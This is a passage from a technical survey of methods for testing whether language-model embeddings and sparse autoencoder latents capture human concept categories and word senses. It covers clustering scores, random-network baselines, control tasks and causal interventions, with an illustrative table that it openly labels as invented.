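where pₛ is the share of a word's uses that have sense s. With logarithms to base 2, a word with two equally common senses has an entropy of 1 bit. A word with 28 senses has an entropy of only 0.31 bits if one sense accounts for 97.3% of its uses and the others for 0.1% each. The 27 rare senses would hardly affect its embedding, but a simple count makes it look 14 times as ambiguous as the word with two senses.

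A rough calculation suggests that Shani and colleagues may still be right about the clusters. If a model sorted 48 items into eight equal categories, like those in Rosch's 1973 list, and placed all of them correctly except for two pairs of ambiguous words that swapped categories, AMI would drop from 1 to about 0.85. The models' best layers typically scored about 0.55, so a few ambiguous words would explain only part of the shortfall. Ambiguous words could matter more for typicality, where a category may have just six items. *Orange* is a highly typical fruit, but its use as a colour probably makes its vector less similar to the vector for *fruit*, which would lower the correlation with people's ratings.

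Researchers could test this directly by removing every word that has a common sense outside its category and scoring the models again. Removing words also makes the categories smaller, so a fair test would compare these scores with those obtained after removing the same number of unambiguous words at random.

Another option is to keep all the words but weight each by how often it has the intended sense. If 40% of the uses of *bat* refer to the animal, its placement among the animals would count as 0.4 of an item. These percentages could come from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators have labelled words with their WordNet senses. The percentages would be imprecise for rare words because SemCor is small.

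If ambiguity causes the errors, misplaced words should end up in the category of their other sense. For example, if *bat* is not grouped with the animals, it should be with the rackets rather than the fruit.

### Do contextual embeddings separate senses?

Contextual embeddings can separate the two meanings of *bat*, but only if the sentence makes the meaning clear. The template that Shani and colleagues used, "This is a ...", leaves *bat* ambiguous. It shows that the word is a noun, though, which rules out most of the 28 senses of *saw*. The sense count therefore overstates how ambiguous *saw* is in their contextual embeddings, but not in their static ones.

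The position of the clue to a word's meaning matters too. Haber and Poesio wrote sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". They had to exclude GPT-2 because it reads from left to right. Both sentences begin with "The newspaper", so the embeddings of *newspaper* were identical.

BERT uses the context on both sides of a word, and its embeddings distinguish word senses. Nair and colleagues trained classifiers on BERT embeddings to identify the senses of 401 words in SemCor. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76, compared with 0.44 for always choosing the most common sense.

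To test whether BERT arranges senses as people do, the same researchers had 105 students place the senses of words on a screen, with related senses close together. The experiment covered 32 words, and each student saw 14. The distances between senses had a correlation of 0.57 with the distances between BERT's average embeddings for those senses, compared with 0.06 for random placements. Both people and BERT put unrelated meanings farther apart than related senses, although the researchers themselves had decided which pairs were related. The match was better for words whose uses were concentrated in a few senses.

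Haber and Poesio asked people to rate how similar a noun's meaning was in two sentences. They tested 28 nouns. In this table, the same-sense column covers words with related senses.

| | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings, from 0 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| BERT-large, cosine | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

BERT's similarity scores covered a narrower range than people's ratings but followed a similar pattern. In both, related senses were much closer to identical senses than to unrelated meanings. Across individual pairs of sentences, cosines from the sum of BERT-large's last four layers correlated with people's ratings at 0.69. But the model did not consistently reproduce the differences people saw between particular senses. Clustering its embeddings separated unrelated meanings and some related senses well, but consistently failed to separate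 other related senses.

Such a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model differs from people. People rated related senses as fairly similar, but a partition can only put the two uses of *chicken* in the same cluster or in different ones.

### PS-Eval

A sparse autoencoder might separate the senses of an ambiguous word by having a different latent for each. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called PS-Eval, which has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, *space* appears in one sentence about astronauts and in another about the gap between someone's teeth.

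The researchers find the latent that responds most strongly to the word in each sentence. Ideally, the same latent responds when the word's meaning is the same, and a different one responds when the meaning changes. These are approximate results for a publicly available autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, calculated from the published rates.

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest latent | 523 (true positives) | 345 (false positives) |
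| Different strongest latents | 33 (false negatives) | 211 (true negatives) |

The autoencoder's accuracy is 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its errors are on pairs with different meanings. It separates only 38% of these pairs (its specificity). Public autoencoders for two other models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, were barely better than guessing, at 51% and 52%.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small to compare activation functions, which determine which latents are active. ReLU keeps all positive values, JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold, and TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest. The researchers rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third by F1. (One figure caption puts JumpReLU first, but the paper's tables support the ranking in the text.)

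F1 is a poor basis for this ranking, because an autoencoder whose strongest latent was always the same would score 0.67. In the fourth layer, ReLU scored 0.76, but no version of JumpReLU or TopK in the paper's tables beat 0.67. One JumpReLU autoencoder had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so it hardly ever separated two meanings and its accuracy was about 50%. The TopK autoencoder with 384 active latents had a lower F1, but its precision and recall imply an accuracy of 67%, so TopK beats JumpReLU on accuracy. ReLU's lead over TopK is uncertain, because one table gives ReLU's accuracy as 66%, while the F1 and recall in other tables imply about 72%.

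In the fourth layer, accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the number of autoencoder latents grew from eight to 64 times the size of the model's vectors, and then levelled off. In the sixth layer, accuracy was still rising at 128 times that size.

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, specificity increased from about the sixth layer. Within the fourth layer, specificity was higher for the output of attention, which brings in information from other words, than for the other components tested. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help the model distinguish meanings. Attention must play some part, because without it the model could not use the rest of the sentence.

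But specificity is weak evidence for this, since latents that respond at random have a specificity of almost 1. The autoencoders for deeper layers also reconstructed their inputs less accurately, so their strongest latents may have changed for reasons unrelated to meaning. Attention had a lower F1 than the other components, as one would expect if its strongest latent often changed when the meaning stayed the same. The researchers recommend looking at several scores together and acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

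### Scores for overlapping groups

If a model can put *bat* in two groups, the reference categories and the score have to allow this too. Almuhareb and Poesio's rule, which accepts any of a noun's possible classes, avoids penalising a model for choosing the other sense but gives no extra credit for finding both. *A comparison of extrinsic clustering evaluation metrics based on formal constraints* instead extends B-cubed to overlapping groups. Let c be the number of clusters that two words share and h the number of reference categories they share. The precision and recall for that pair are

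precision = min(c, h)/c and recall = min(c, h)/h

Each word's precision is the average over all words that share a cluster with it, including itself, and its recall is the average over all words that share a category with it. The overall score is calculated from these as in ordinary B-cubed, and equals the ordinary score when no groups overlap.

The scores cover five words. The model and the reference list both group *robin* and *crow* as flying animals and *racket* and *glove* as sports equipment, so they can differ only on the fifth word, *bat*.

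| Model's group for *bat* | Reference: animals | Reference: equipment | Reference: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| equipment | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| both | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

If the reference list includes both senses of a word, a model scores 0.87 for finding either one and 1 for finding both. If the list includes only one sense, the score depends on whether the model's clusters happen to use the same one. A mismatch lowers ARI even more, from 1 to 0.17.

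A model can't raise its score by indiscriminately adding words to extra groups. In one example from the paper that introduced the extended score, duplicating a correct cluster reduced precision from 1 to 0.86, and further duplication reduced it to 0.81.

However, extended B-cubed can give a perfect score to the wrong groups. Suppose a model groups three words in pairs, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, while the reference categories are {a, b, c}, {a}, {b} and {c}. The two lists have no group in common, but in each list every pair of words shares exactly one group and every word belongs to exactly two, so precision and recall are both 1. In *MOCICE-BCubed F1*, Rosales-Méndez and Ramírez-Cruz (2015) argue that only an exact match should get the top score, and describe a version of B-cubed that meets this condition.

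Rabbany and Zaïane review other scores for overlapping groups. The omega index counts a pair of words as a match only when the number of clusters they share equals the number of categories they share. If two words share two categories, putting them together in one cluster scores no higher than keeping them apart. Some versions of NMI for overlapping groups compare each cluster only with its best match, and can rank two clusterings in the opposite order to ordinary NMI even when no groups overlap.

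Rabbany and Zaïane propose a version of ARI that uses the size of the difference between the two counts for each pair of words. Unlike extended B-cubed, it corrects for chance, so it is better for comparing models with different numbers of clusters. It would also give a perfect score in the example with three words, because it uses the same counts.

### How finely to divide senses

Even with a suitable score, the result depends on how many senses the dictionary distinguishes. Suppose a model puts *saw* in one cluster by itself, and no other word in the test shares any of its 28 WordNet senses. The model's extended B-cubed recall for *saw* is 1/28, or about 0.04. If a less detailed dictionary merged these senses into four, recall would rise to 0.25 without any change in the model.

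*To Word Senses and Beyond* (Liétard, Denis and Keller, 2024) shows how strongly fine distinctions can affect a real comparison. The study used 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns from SemCor, covering 3,855 WordNet synsets. Its method first clusters the BERT-large embeddings of each noun into senses, then clusters the average embeddings of those senses across nouns. *Trial* could therefore share one cluster with *test* and belong to another in its legal sense. These are extended B-cubed scores for the method and some alternatives.

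| | All synsets | Synsets with two or more words |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster per noun, no model | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Correct number of senses, no nouns grouped together | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| BERT-large, senses of each noun only (k-means) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| BERT-large, senses and then shared concepts (agglomerative) | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In this text, 88% of the synsets were represented by only one noun, so a method could score well overall without grouping different nouns. Giving every noun its own cluster scored 0.61 without using any embeddings, only slightly less than the full method's 0.66. On the remaining 12% of synsets, where grouping nouns is necessary, the full method did clearly better than the alternatives. The overall score therefore mostly measures how well a method divides each noun into senses, and is weak evidence of whether it groups words by shared meaning.

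Liétard and colleagues also examined 123 clusters that contained at least two nouns. Of the clusters with four or more nouns, they judged 17% to be synonyms, 35% near-synonyms and 48% related words. One cluster of related words, *dirt*, *sand* and *mud*, is a mistake if the reference categories are synsets, but correct if one of them is materials found in the ground. Fewer than 10% of clusters of any size had no clear connection in meaning.

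No single level of detail is correct, because people's judgments of senses form a continuum. Haber and Poesio compared people's ratings for different pairs of related senses of the same word and found significant differences in almost a quarter of the comparisons. Any dictionary has to choose where to divide this continuum. PS-Eval, for example, treats *space* as having the same meaning in sentences about a clearing in the jungle and a gap between teeth, though a more detailed dictionary could reasonably separate them.

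For a test of broad categories such as animals and sports equipment, researchers can merge all of a word's senses that fall in the same category. Cricket bats and baseball bats then count as one sense of "bat", so the score doesn't depend on whether the dictionary separates them. The animal remains a separate sense. Merging senses changes how much agreement would occur by chance, so researchers need to recalculate the baseline.

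## Agreement that arises without learned meaning

A model that has learned nothing can score well above zero on ARI and AMI, even though both average zero for clusters that match human categories only by chance. Suppose that the word list includes *hummingbird*, *mockingbird*, *blackbird*, *strawberry*, *cranberry* and *blackberry*. Suppose also that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits each word before "bird" or "berry", so that *hummingbird* becomes "humming" and "bird", and that the untrained model gives each token a random vector.

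Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. If each has length 1 and a word's embedding is the average of its two token vectors, words that share a token have a cosine of about 0.5, and words that share none have a cosine of about 0. K-means with two clusters then separates the birds from the berries perfectly, even though *blackbird* and *blackberry* also share a token. The ARI is 1. Its correction for chance doesn't remove this effect of wording, or the effect of word frequency. To measure how much of a score depends on learned meaning, researchers need a null baseline, which is the score that the same procedure gives for something without the learned meaning.

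### What each baseline rules out

Researchers can randomise the labels, the model or the method, and each choice tests a different hypothesis. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) makes this point about brain recordings, but it also applies to concept clusters.

| Baseline | What a clearly higher score for the trained model rules out |
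|---|---|
| Permuted labels | luck, including luck in choosing the best layer |
| Untrained model | shared tokens and the model's architecture as the full explanation |
| Random features | a large set of latents in which some fit by accident |
| Vectors built from spelling | shared letters as the full explanation |
| Vectors built from co-occurrence counts | simple word statistics as the full explanation |

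A researcher permutes the labels by shuffling the human categories among the words and repeating the whole analysis many times. This adds something to ARI and AMI only if the analysis includes a choice that depends on the labels, such as picking the layer that scores best. If a model has 32 independent layers, and each layer's chance scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best layer would average about 0.10 on meaningless labels. (Real layers resemble one another, so the figure would be lower.) *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026) shuffled the input features, refitted the same models and checked that the correlations with real ratings averaged close to zero. An average far from zero would have meant that the procedure itself was producing correlations.

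*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with brain responses, uses an untrained model as a "matched reference" to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and any fitted step. This comparison doesn't show which part of the training mattered, so the study also compares models trained in the same way on different text, either simple stories or computer code.

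*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. It recommends applying an interpretability method to many randomised models and comparing the real model's result with the distribution of results from those models. Its suggestions include randomising all the weights, resetting one block of the network, using partly trained models and rotating the vectors at random. Rotation is useless for testing clusters because it leaves every distance and cosine unchanged, so k-means would find the same groups.

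*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) compares image networks with activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. As the title indicates, the choice of how to scale the networks' activity can determine whether trained or untrained networks match V1 activity better.

For a spelling baseline, a researcher can represent each word by its three-letter sequences, so that *blackbird* and *hummingbird* share "bir" and "ird". This baseline is useful because many of the clusters that Sajjad and colleagues studied consist of words with shared letter strings. Co-occurrence counts are a stricter comparison. They carry meaning, so a model that only equals them may have learned the categories, but the match is no evidence that it learned anything more complex than which words appear together. Word2vec, which learns from co-occurrences, scored about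 as well on psychologists' categories as models many times its size. Training it on shuffled text, as Valentini and colleagues did, gives a baseline for frequency alone.

### Control tasks

Researchers had earlier used meaningless labels to test probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's vectors. An accurate probe could mean either that the vectors contain the property or that the probe learned it from the training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to distinguish the two. Each word gets a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so *papers* might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

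The vectors came from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its success on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have memorised most of the answers.

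Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network that took ELMo's character-based word vectors as input. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on its output and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives almost no evidence that the second layer had learned about grammar from context. The layer's selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it used ELMo's layer. The untrained network still involved some learning, because its input word vectors had been trained.

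*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unlike language, because they give each word a single random label, while a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb in real text. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method learned the random labels with 74.5% accuracy. This made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Vectors that identify each word already contain the information a probe needs to learn the random labels, so success on a control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

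Clustering never trains on the human labels, so it can't memorise them. For k-means, a control task would amount to permuting the labels. Control tasks matter more when researchers fit a model's distances to human answers, as Avitan and Golan did. Restricting the shuffle is useful in both cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the position. Similarly, shuffling word-category labels only among words of similar frequency would keep any link between frequency and category in the baseline.

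### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers often judge a latent by how well a short description predicts when it is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used system for this. One language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. Another model then uses the description in one of several tests. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens.

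Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these tests to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
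- the same randomised model, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control in which the trained model received new random noise for every token, so that a word had a different vector each time it occurred

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by the probability that the test ranks a correct passage above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Detection gave similar results. The randomised versions did worse in the smallest models, so training sometimes affects the scores. But the gap narrowed in larger models, which are the ones researchers mostly want to interpret.

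### How a random network preserves its input

A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe, because its input is meaningful text. Every occurrence of *papers* enters the network as the same vector. The layers change that vector arbitrarily but in similar ways each time, so the vectors for *papers* stay close together. A latent that points in their direction is active on *papers* and little else, so "the word papers" describes it very well. The noise control breaks the link between a word and its vector, which is why its latents are so hard to describe.

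Heap and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. Suppose that an input x is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature and z contains their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features now have different directions, but the same few are active with the same strengths. An autoencoder can look for them in the new vectors much as it would have in the old ones. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In the researchers' toy experiments, random networks even seemed to make some inputs sparser. The researchers leave open whether language models with random weights mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

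The automatic descriptions can make these latents look more like concepts than they are. One latent from a fully randomised model was active on the token *Christian* in its top examples, two of which mentioned Hans Christian Andersen, but its description refers to nouns "often related to religion or technology". Another responded to "lat" in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times*, in *superlativeness*, and in the surname Dovlatov, but its description covers places, people, organisations and time.

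Heap and colleagues measure how closely a latent is tied to particular tokens by calculating the entropy of its activation across the tokens in its strongest examples, much as Nair and colleagues did for a word's senses. A latent that responds only to *papers* has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to *robin*, *crow*, *owl* and *duck* has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones. High entropy alone doesn't indicate a concept, since the noise control had the highest entropy. But only the trained model had latents that were both active on many different tokens and well described. A bird latent would need both properties, so researchers should look for latents that combine them instead of averaging the description scores.

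### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder instead of the model. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. They then trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, and measured how well these rebuilt the data by the explained variance,

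1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and E is the average over the data. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version with equally common features, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, found just three of the 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, an autoencoder can rebuild a vector fairly well from the wrong ingredients.

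Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared normal autoencoders with versions they had partly prevented from learning. An autoencoder has input weights, which determine when each latent is active, and output directions, which determine what it adds to the rebuilt vector. In two baselines, one of these parts stayed fixed at random values. In a third, each output direction could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

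| | Fully trained | Outputs nearly fixed | Outputs fixed | Inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing replaces latents for Paris, for example, with those for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. On automatic interpretability, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87. (The paper's results section gives 0.88 for the version with nearly fixed outputs.) Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

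The headline comparison gives the baselines an advantage because it uses the best one for each score. The version with fixed outputs scored 0.69 on probing, nearly matching the trained autoencoder, but fell far behind on editing. The version with nearly fixed outputs did the reverse. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

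"Nearly fixed" vectors also have a lot of room for learning. A vector of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent could align with a real bird direction far more closely than it would by chance. But raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits the perpendicular component to 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The vectors' freedom to move therefore explains only part of the baseline's success.

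The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. In that layer, the score could hardly have distinguished a good autoencoder from a useless one. On Gemma, the 0.55 for fixed outputs is close to the floor, but the 0.73 for nearly fixed outputs is well above it.

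### Replies from defenders

Defenders of sparse autoencoders mostly accept these results but attribute them to flaws in the scoring. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse in quality than those from real language models. Another points out that the random-network latents shown in Heap and colleagues' paper each respond to a single token, which makes them the easiest kind to describe.

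Earlier work had provided some evidence for this view. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had shuffled the weights of a one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on it. Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as *file* or *nature*, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation of the rest. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

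They also argued that a latent's effects on the model's output are better evidence than the text that activates it. The autoencoder learns from activations in the middle of the network, without information about how later parts use them. If strengthening a latent for Arabic text makes the model write Arabic, patterns in the input alone can't explain the result. This is a good argument, but partly random autoencoders also succeed at causal editing, so tests of effects need baselines too.

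The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs". The scores are also noisy. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examines SAEBench, the collection of tests that includes the sparse probing task, and recommends abandoning two of its other scores. A difference like that between 0.69 and 0.72 is therefore weak evidence either way. So a high description score isn't enough to support a claim to have found a bird latent. The latent should also respond to many different birds, including ones whose names share no tokens.

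### Sentences that look alike

Shared wording affects trained models too. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a lookalike that shares most of the original's words but differs in meaning. In one set, the original is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", the paraphrase describes individuals positioned close to the table, and the lookalike changes "open" to "closed".

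A model succeeds on a triplet if the original a and the paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the lookalike l. The success rate over a set D of triplets is

SR = (1/|D|) Σ 1[d(a, p) < min(d(a, l), d(p, l))]

where d is the distance between two sentence embeddings after scaling them to length 1, and 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the three distances were in random order, the rate would be one third.

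Wording alone does worse than that. Suppose each word in the pizza example has its own random vector and a sentence is the average of its words' vectors. The original and the lookalike share eight of their nine words, so their cosine is about 8/9, or 0.89. The paraphrase has 11 words and shares six with the original, so their cosine is about 6/√(9 × 11), or 0.60. A representation based only on wording therefore fails this triplet, because it places the lookalike closer to the original than the paraphrase. Shared wording can raise a model's score on word lists like the one with hummingbirds and strawberries, but it lowers the score on these triplets.

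The researchers tested every layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, as well as two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Failures occurred in every layer. Performance often dipped around the middle of the network and improved in later layers, especially in models trained to follow instructions. A linear probe also had the most trouble identifying which token a vector came from around the middle, so shared wording can affect similarity even where individual words are hard to recover.

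The embedding models were almost perfect on triplets where the lookalike mostly changed a name, such as from Justin Fleming to Andrew Durante in a sentence about where someone came from. They did much worse when the lookalike changed only an attribute or a relation, for example by moving a motorcycle from inside a building to outside it.

A failure on this test does not always mean that the model misunderstood the sentences. Open and closed pizza boxes are similar, and a person sorting sentences by topic would put the original and the lookalike together. The test counts sentences as similar only if they describe the same situation, which is reasonable for paraphrases but not for every use of embeddings. The effect can still matter in practice. Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore, which rates summaries by comparing contextual embeddings, on correct summaries and on lookalikes that reused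 wording without summarising the document. In 64% of cases, the lookalike scored at least as high as the correct summary.

These triplets contain whole sentences, so they don't show how much shared wording affects clusters of single words. A similar test for categories would check whether *blackbird* and *robin* are closer to each other than either is to *blackberry*.

### Reading a score against its baselines

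The invented AMI scores below are for a trained model and four baselines on a list of animals, plants and tools. The second column leaves out words that share a token with another word on the list, so *blackbird* and *blackberry* can't both stay. Each model's score comes from its best layer.

| | Full list | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Trained model, permuted labels | 0.06 | 0.07 |
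| Untrained model | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Three-letter sequences | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The permuted labels score 0.06 instead of zero because the researcher picked the best layer each time, so 0.06 is the right comparison for the untrained model. On the full list, the untrained model scores 0.19 and the letter sequences do about as well, which suggests that the agreement comes from shared wording. Without shared tokens, the untrained model's score falls to the level of the permuted labels.

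The trained model's score drops by only 0.06 in the second column, where the shared tokens are gone, so most of its match must come from something else. This is better evidence than the 0.36 difference between 0.55 and 0.19. That difference can't be treated as the contribution of meaning, because AMI scores aren't additive and the trained model may get the same words right for a different reason. If another model had scored 0.30 on the full list and 0.09 on the shorter one, most of its apparent knowledge of the categories would have come from shared wording.

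The trained model has a smaller lead over co-occurrence counts, of 0.13 on the full list and 0.09 on the shorter one. With a few dozen words, either gap could be due to the choice of items. The researcher could check by scoring both on many random subsets of the words and counting how often the model scores higher. If it does so almost every time, it has probably learned something about the categories that the counts miss. If it does so only slightly more than half the time, the results show that the model learned the categories from text, but not that it represents them any better than the counts do.

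## Whether models use the categories they appear to have

Baselines can show that a model learned its categories from text, but not that it uses them. Suppose a model represents each animal by two numbers. The first is 1 for birds and 0 for other animals, and the second is 1 for animals that fly and 0 for those that don't. An analyst could identify every bird from the first number. But if only the second number affects how the model completes "A robin can ...", changing the first would not change the answer, so the model would not be using the bird category, at least for that question.

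*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. A test with sentences built from templates gave the same result.

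A model can also use a category that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the objects' vectors for others changed the models' answers, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the objects' vectors, but swapping them no longer changed the answers. So a poor probe or clustering score is weak evidence that a model ignores a category.

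### How an intervention works

To find out whether a model's output depends on a category, researchers change the category inside the model and observe what happens.

1. They find where the model represents the category, for example by training a linear probe to separate birds from fish. The probe gives a direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. They change the model's vector h along that direction and let the later layers run as usual.
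3. They check whether answers that depend on the category change as they should. If a robin now counts as a fish, the model should expect it to have gills.
4. They check that other answers stay the same, such as which letter *robin* begins with.

The simplest change is to remove whatever lies along w.

h′ = h − (h · w)w

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues used this method to measure how much a model had relied on the feature, based on the change in its performance.

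Replacing a feature is more informative than removing it, because researchers can predict a specific new answer and not just a worse one. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with relative clauses, such as "that the man holds" in "the keys that the man holds are old". They altered how versions of BERT encoded whether a word was inside such a clause. The models' word predictions then changed in line with English grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats such experiments as preliminary evidence, which decoding alone can't provide, that models represent syntax.

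Interventions can have side effects. Suppose the direction for birds and the direction the model uses for flying have a cosine of 0.6, and the vector for *robin* has a component of 1 along each. Removing the bird direction also lowers the flying component from 1 to 0.4. The model might then stop predicting that robins fly, even if it had never used the bird category. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) warns that researchers often can't ensure they change only the property they mean to. An intervention can also fail because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. And since partly random autoencoders did well on causal editing, a successful edit should also be compared with a baseline.

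A probe may also point to the wrong features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) chose which latents of a sparse autoencoder to change by using a probe that detects whether a statement is true. Changing the latents closest to the probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. When the researchers also considered how active each latent was, the figure rose to 17.6%.

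*TAXI* (2024) uses several methods to edit Llama-2's weights so that a subject's category changes, then checks whether the properties that follow from the new category change as well. Two methods had some success, but people were nearly twice as accurate on the same task. An edit might change only the model's answer to a question about the category, and not the representation it uses for everything else, so the result doesn't show that Llama-2 ignores categories.

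### Passing properties on to new members

If a model uses what it has learned about robins, telling it that a "wug" is a robin should be enough for it to conclude that a wug can fly. Psychologists call this property inheritance. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested it in 22 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-J, the largest at 6 billion parameters.

The researchers started from lists of properties that people gave for everyday concepts. The lists had large gaps (participants mentioned breathing for only 6 of 152 animals), so the researchers used a version with the gaps filled in by hand. They then built 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is correct if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after *robin* than after *penguin*. When the researchers chose the wrong concept at random, even the weakest model scored 71%. When they chose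 a similar one, such as a shark to pair with a walrus for "is a mammal", the best score was 76%.

The next test introduces a new word: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." The hardest version adds a distractor, "A dax is a penguin", either before the sentence about the wug or between it and the conclusion. The model must then attach flying to the wug and not the dax. These are average accuracies for animals, where guessing would score 50%. The last two columns divide the pairs by whether the model had been right about the real animals. (The figures for known facts are approximate, calculated from the published averages.)

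| | All pairs | Fact known | Fact not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real animals | 67% | | |
| New word | 69% | 82% | 41% |
| New word, distractor before | 59% | 61% | 56% |
| New word, distractor in between | 47% | 49% | 43% |

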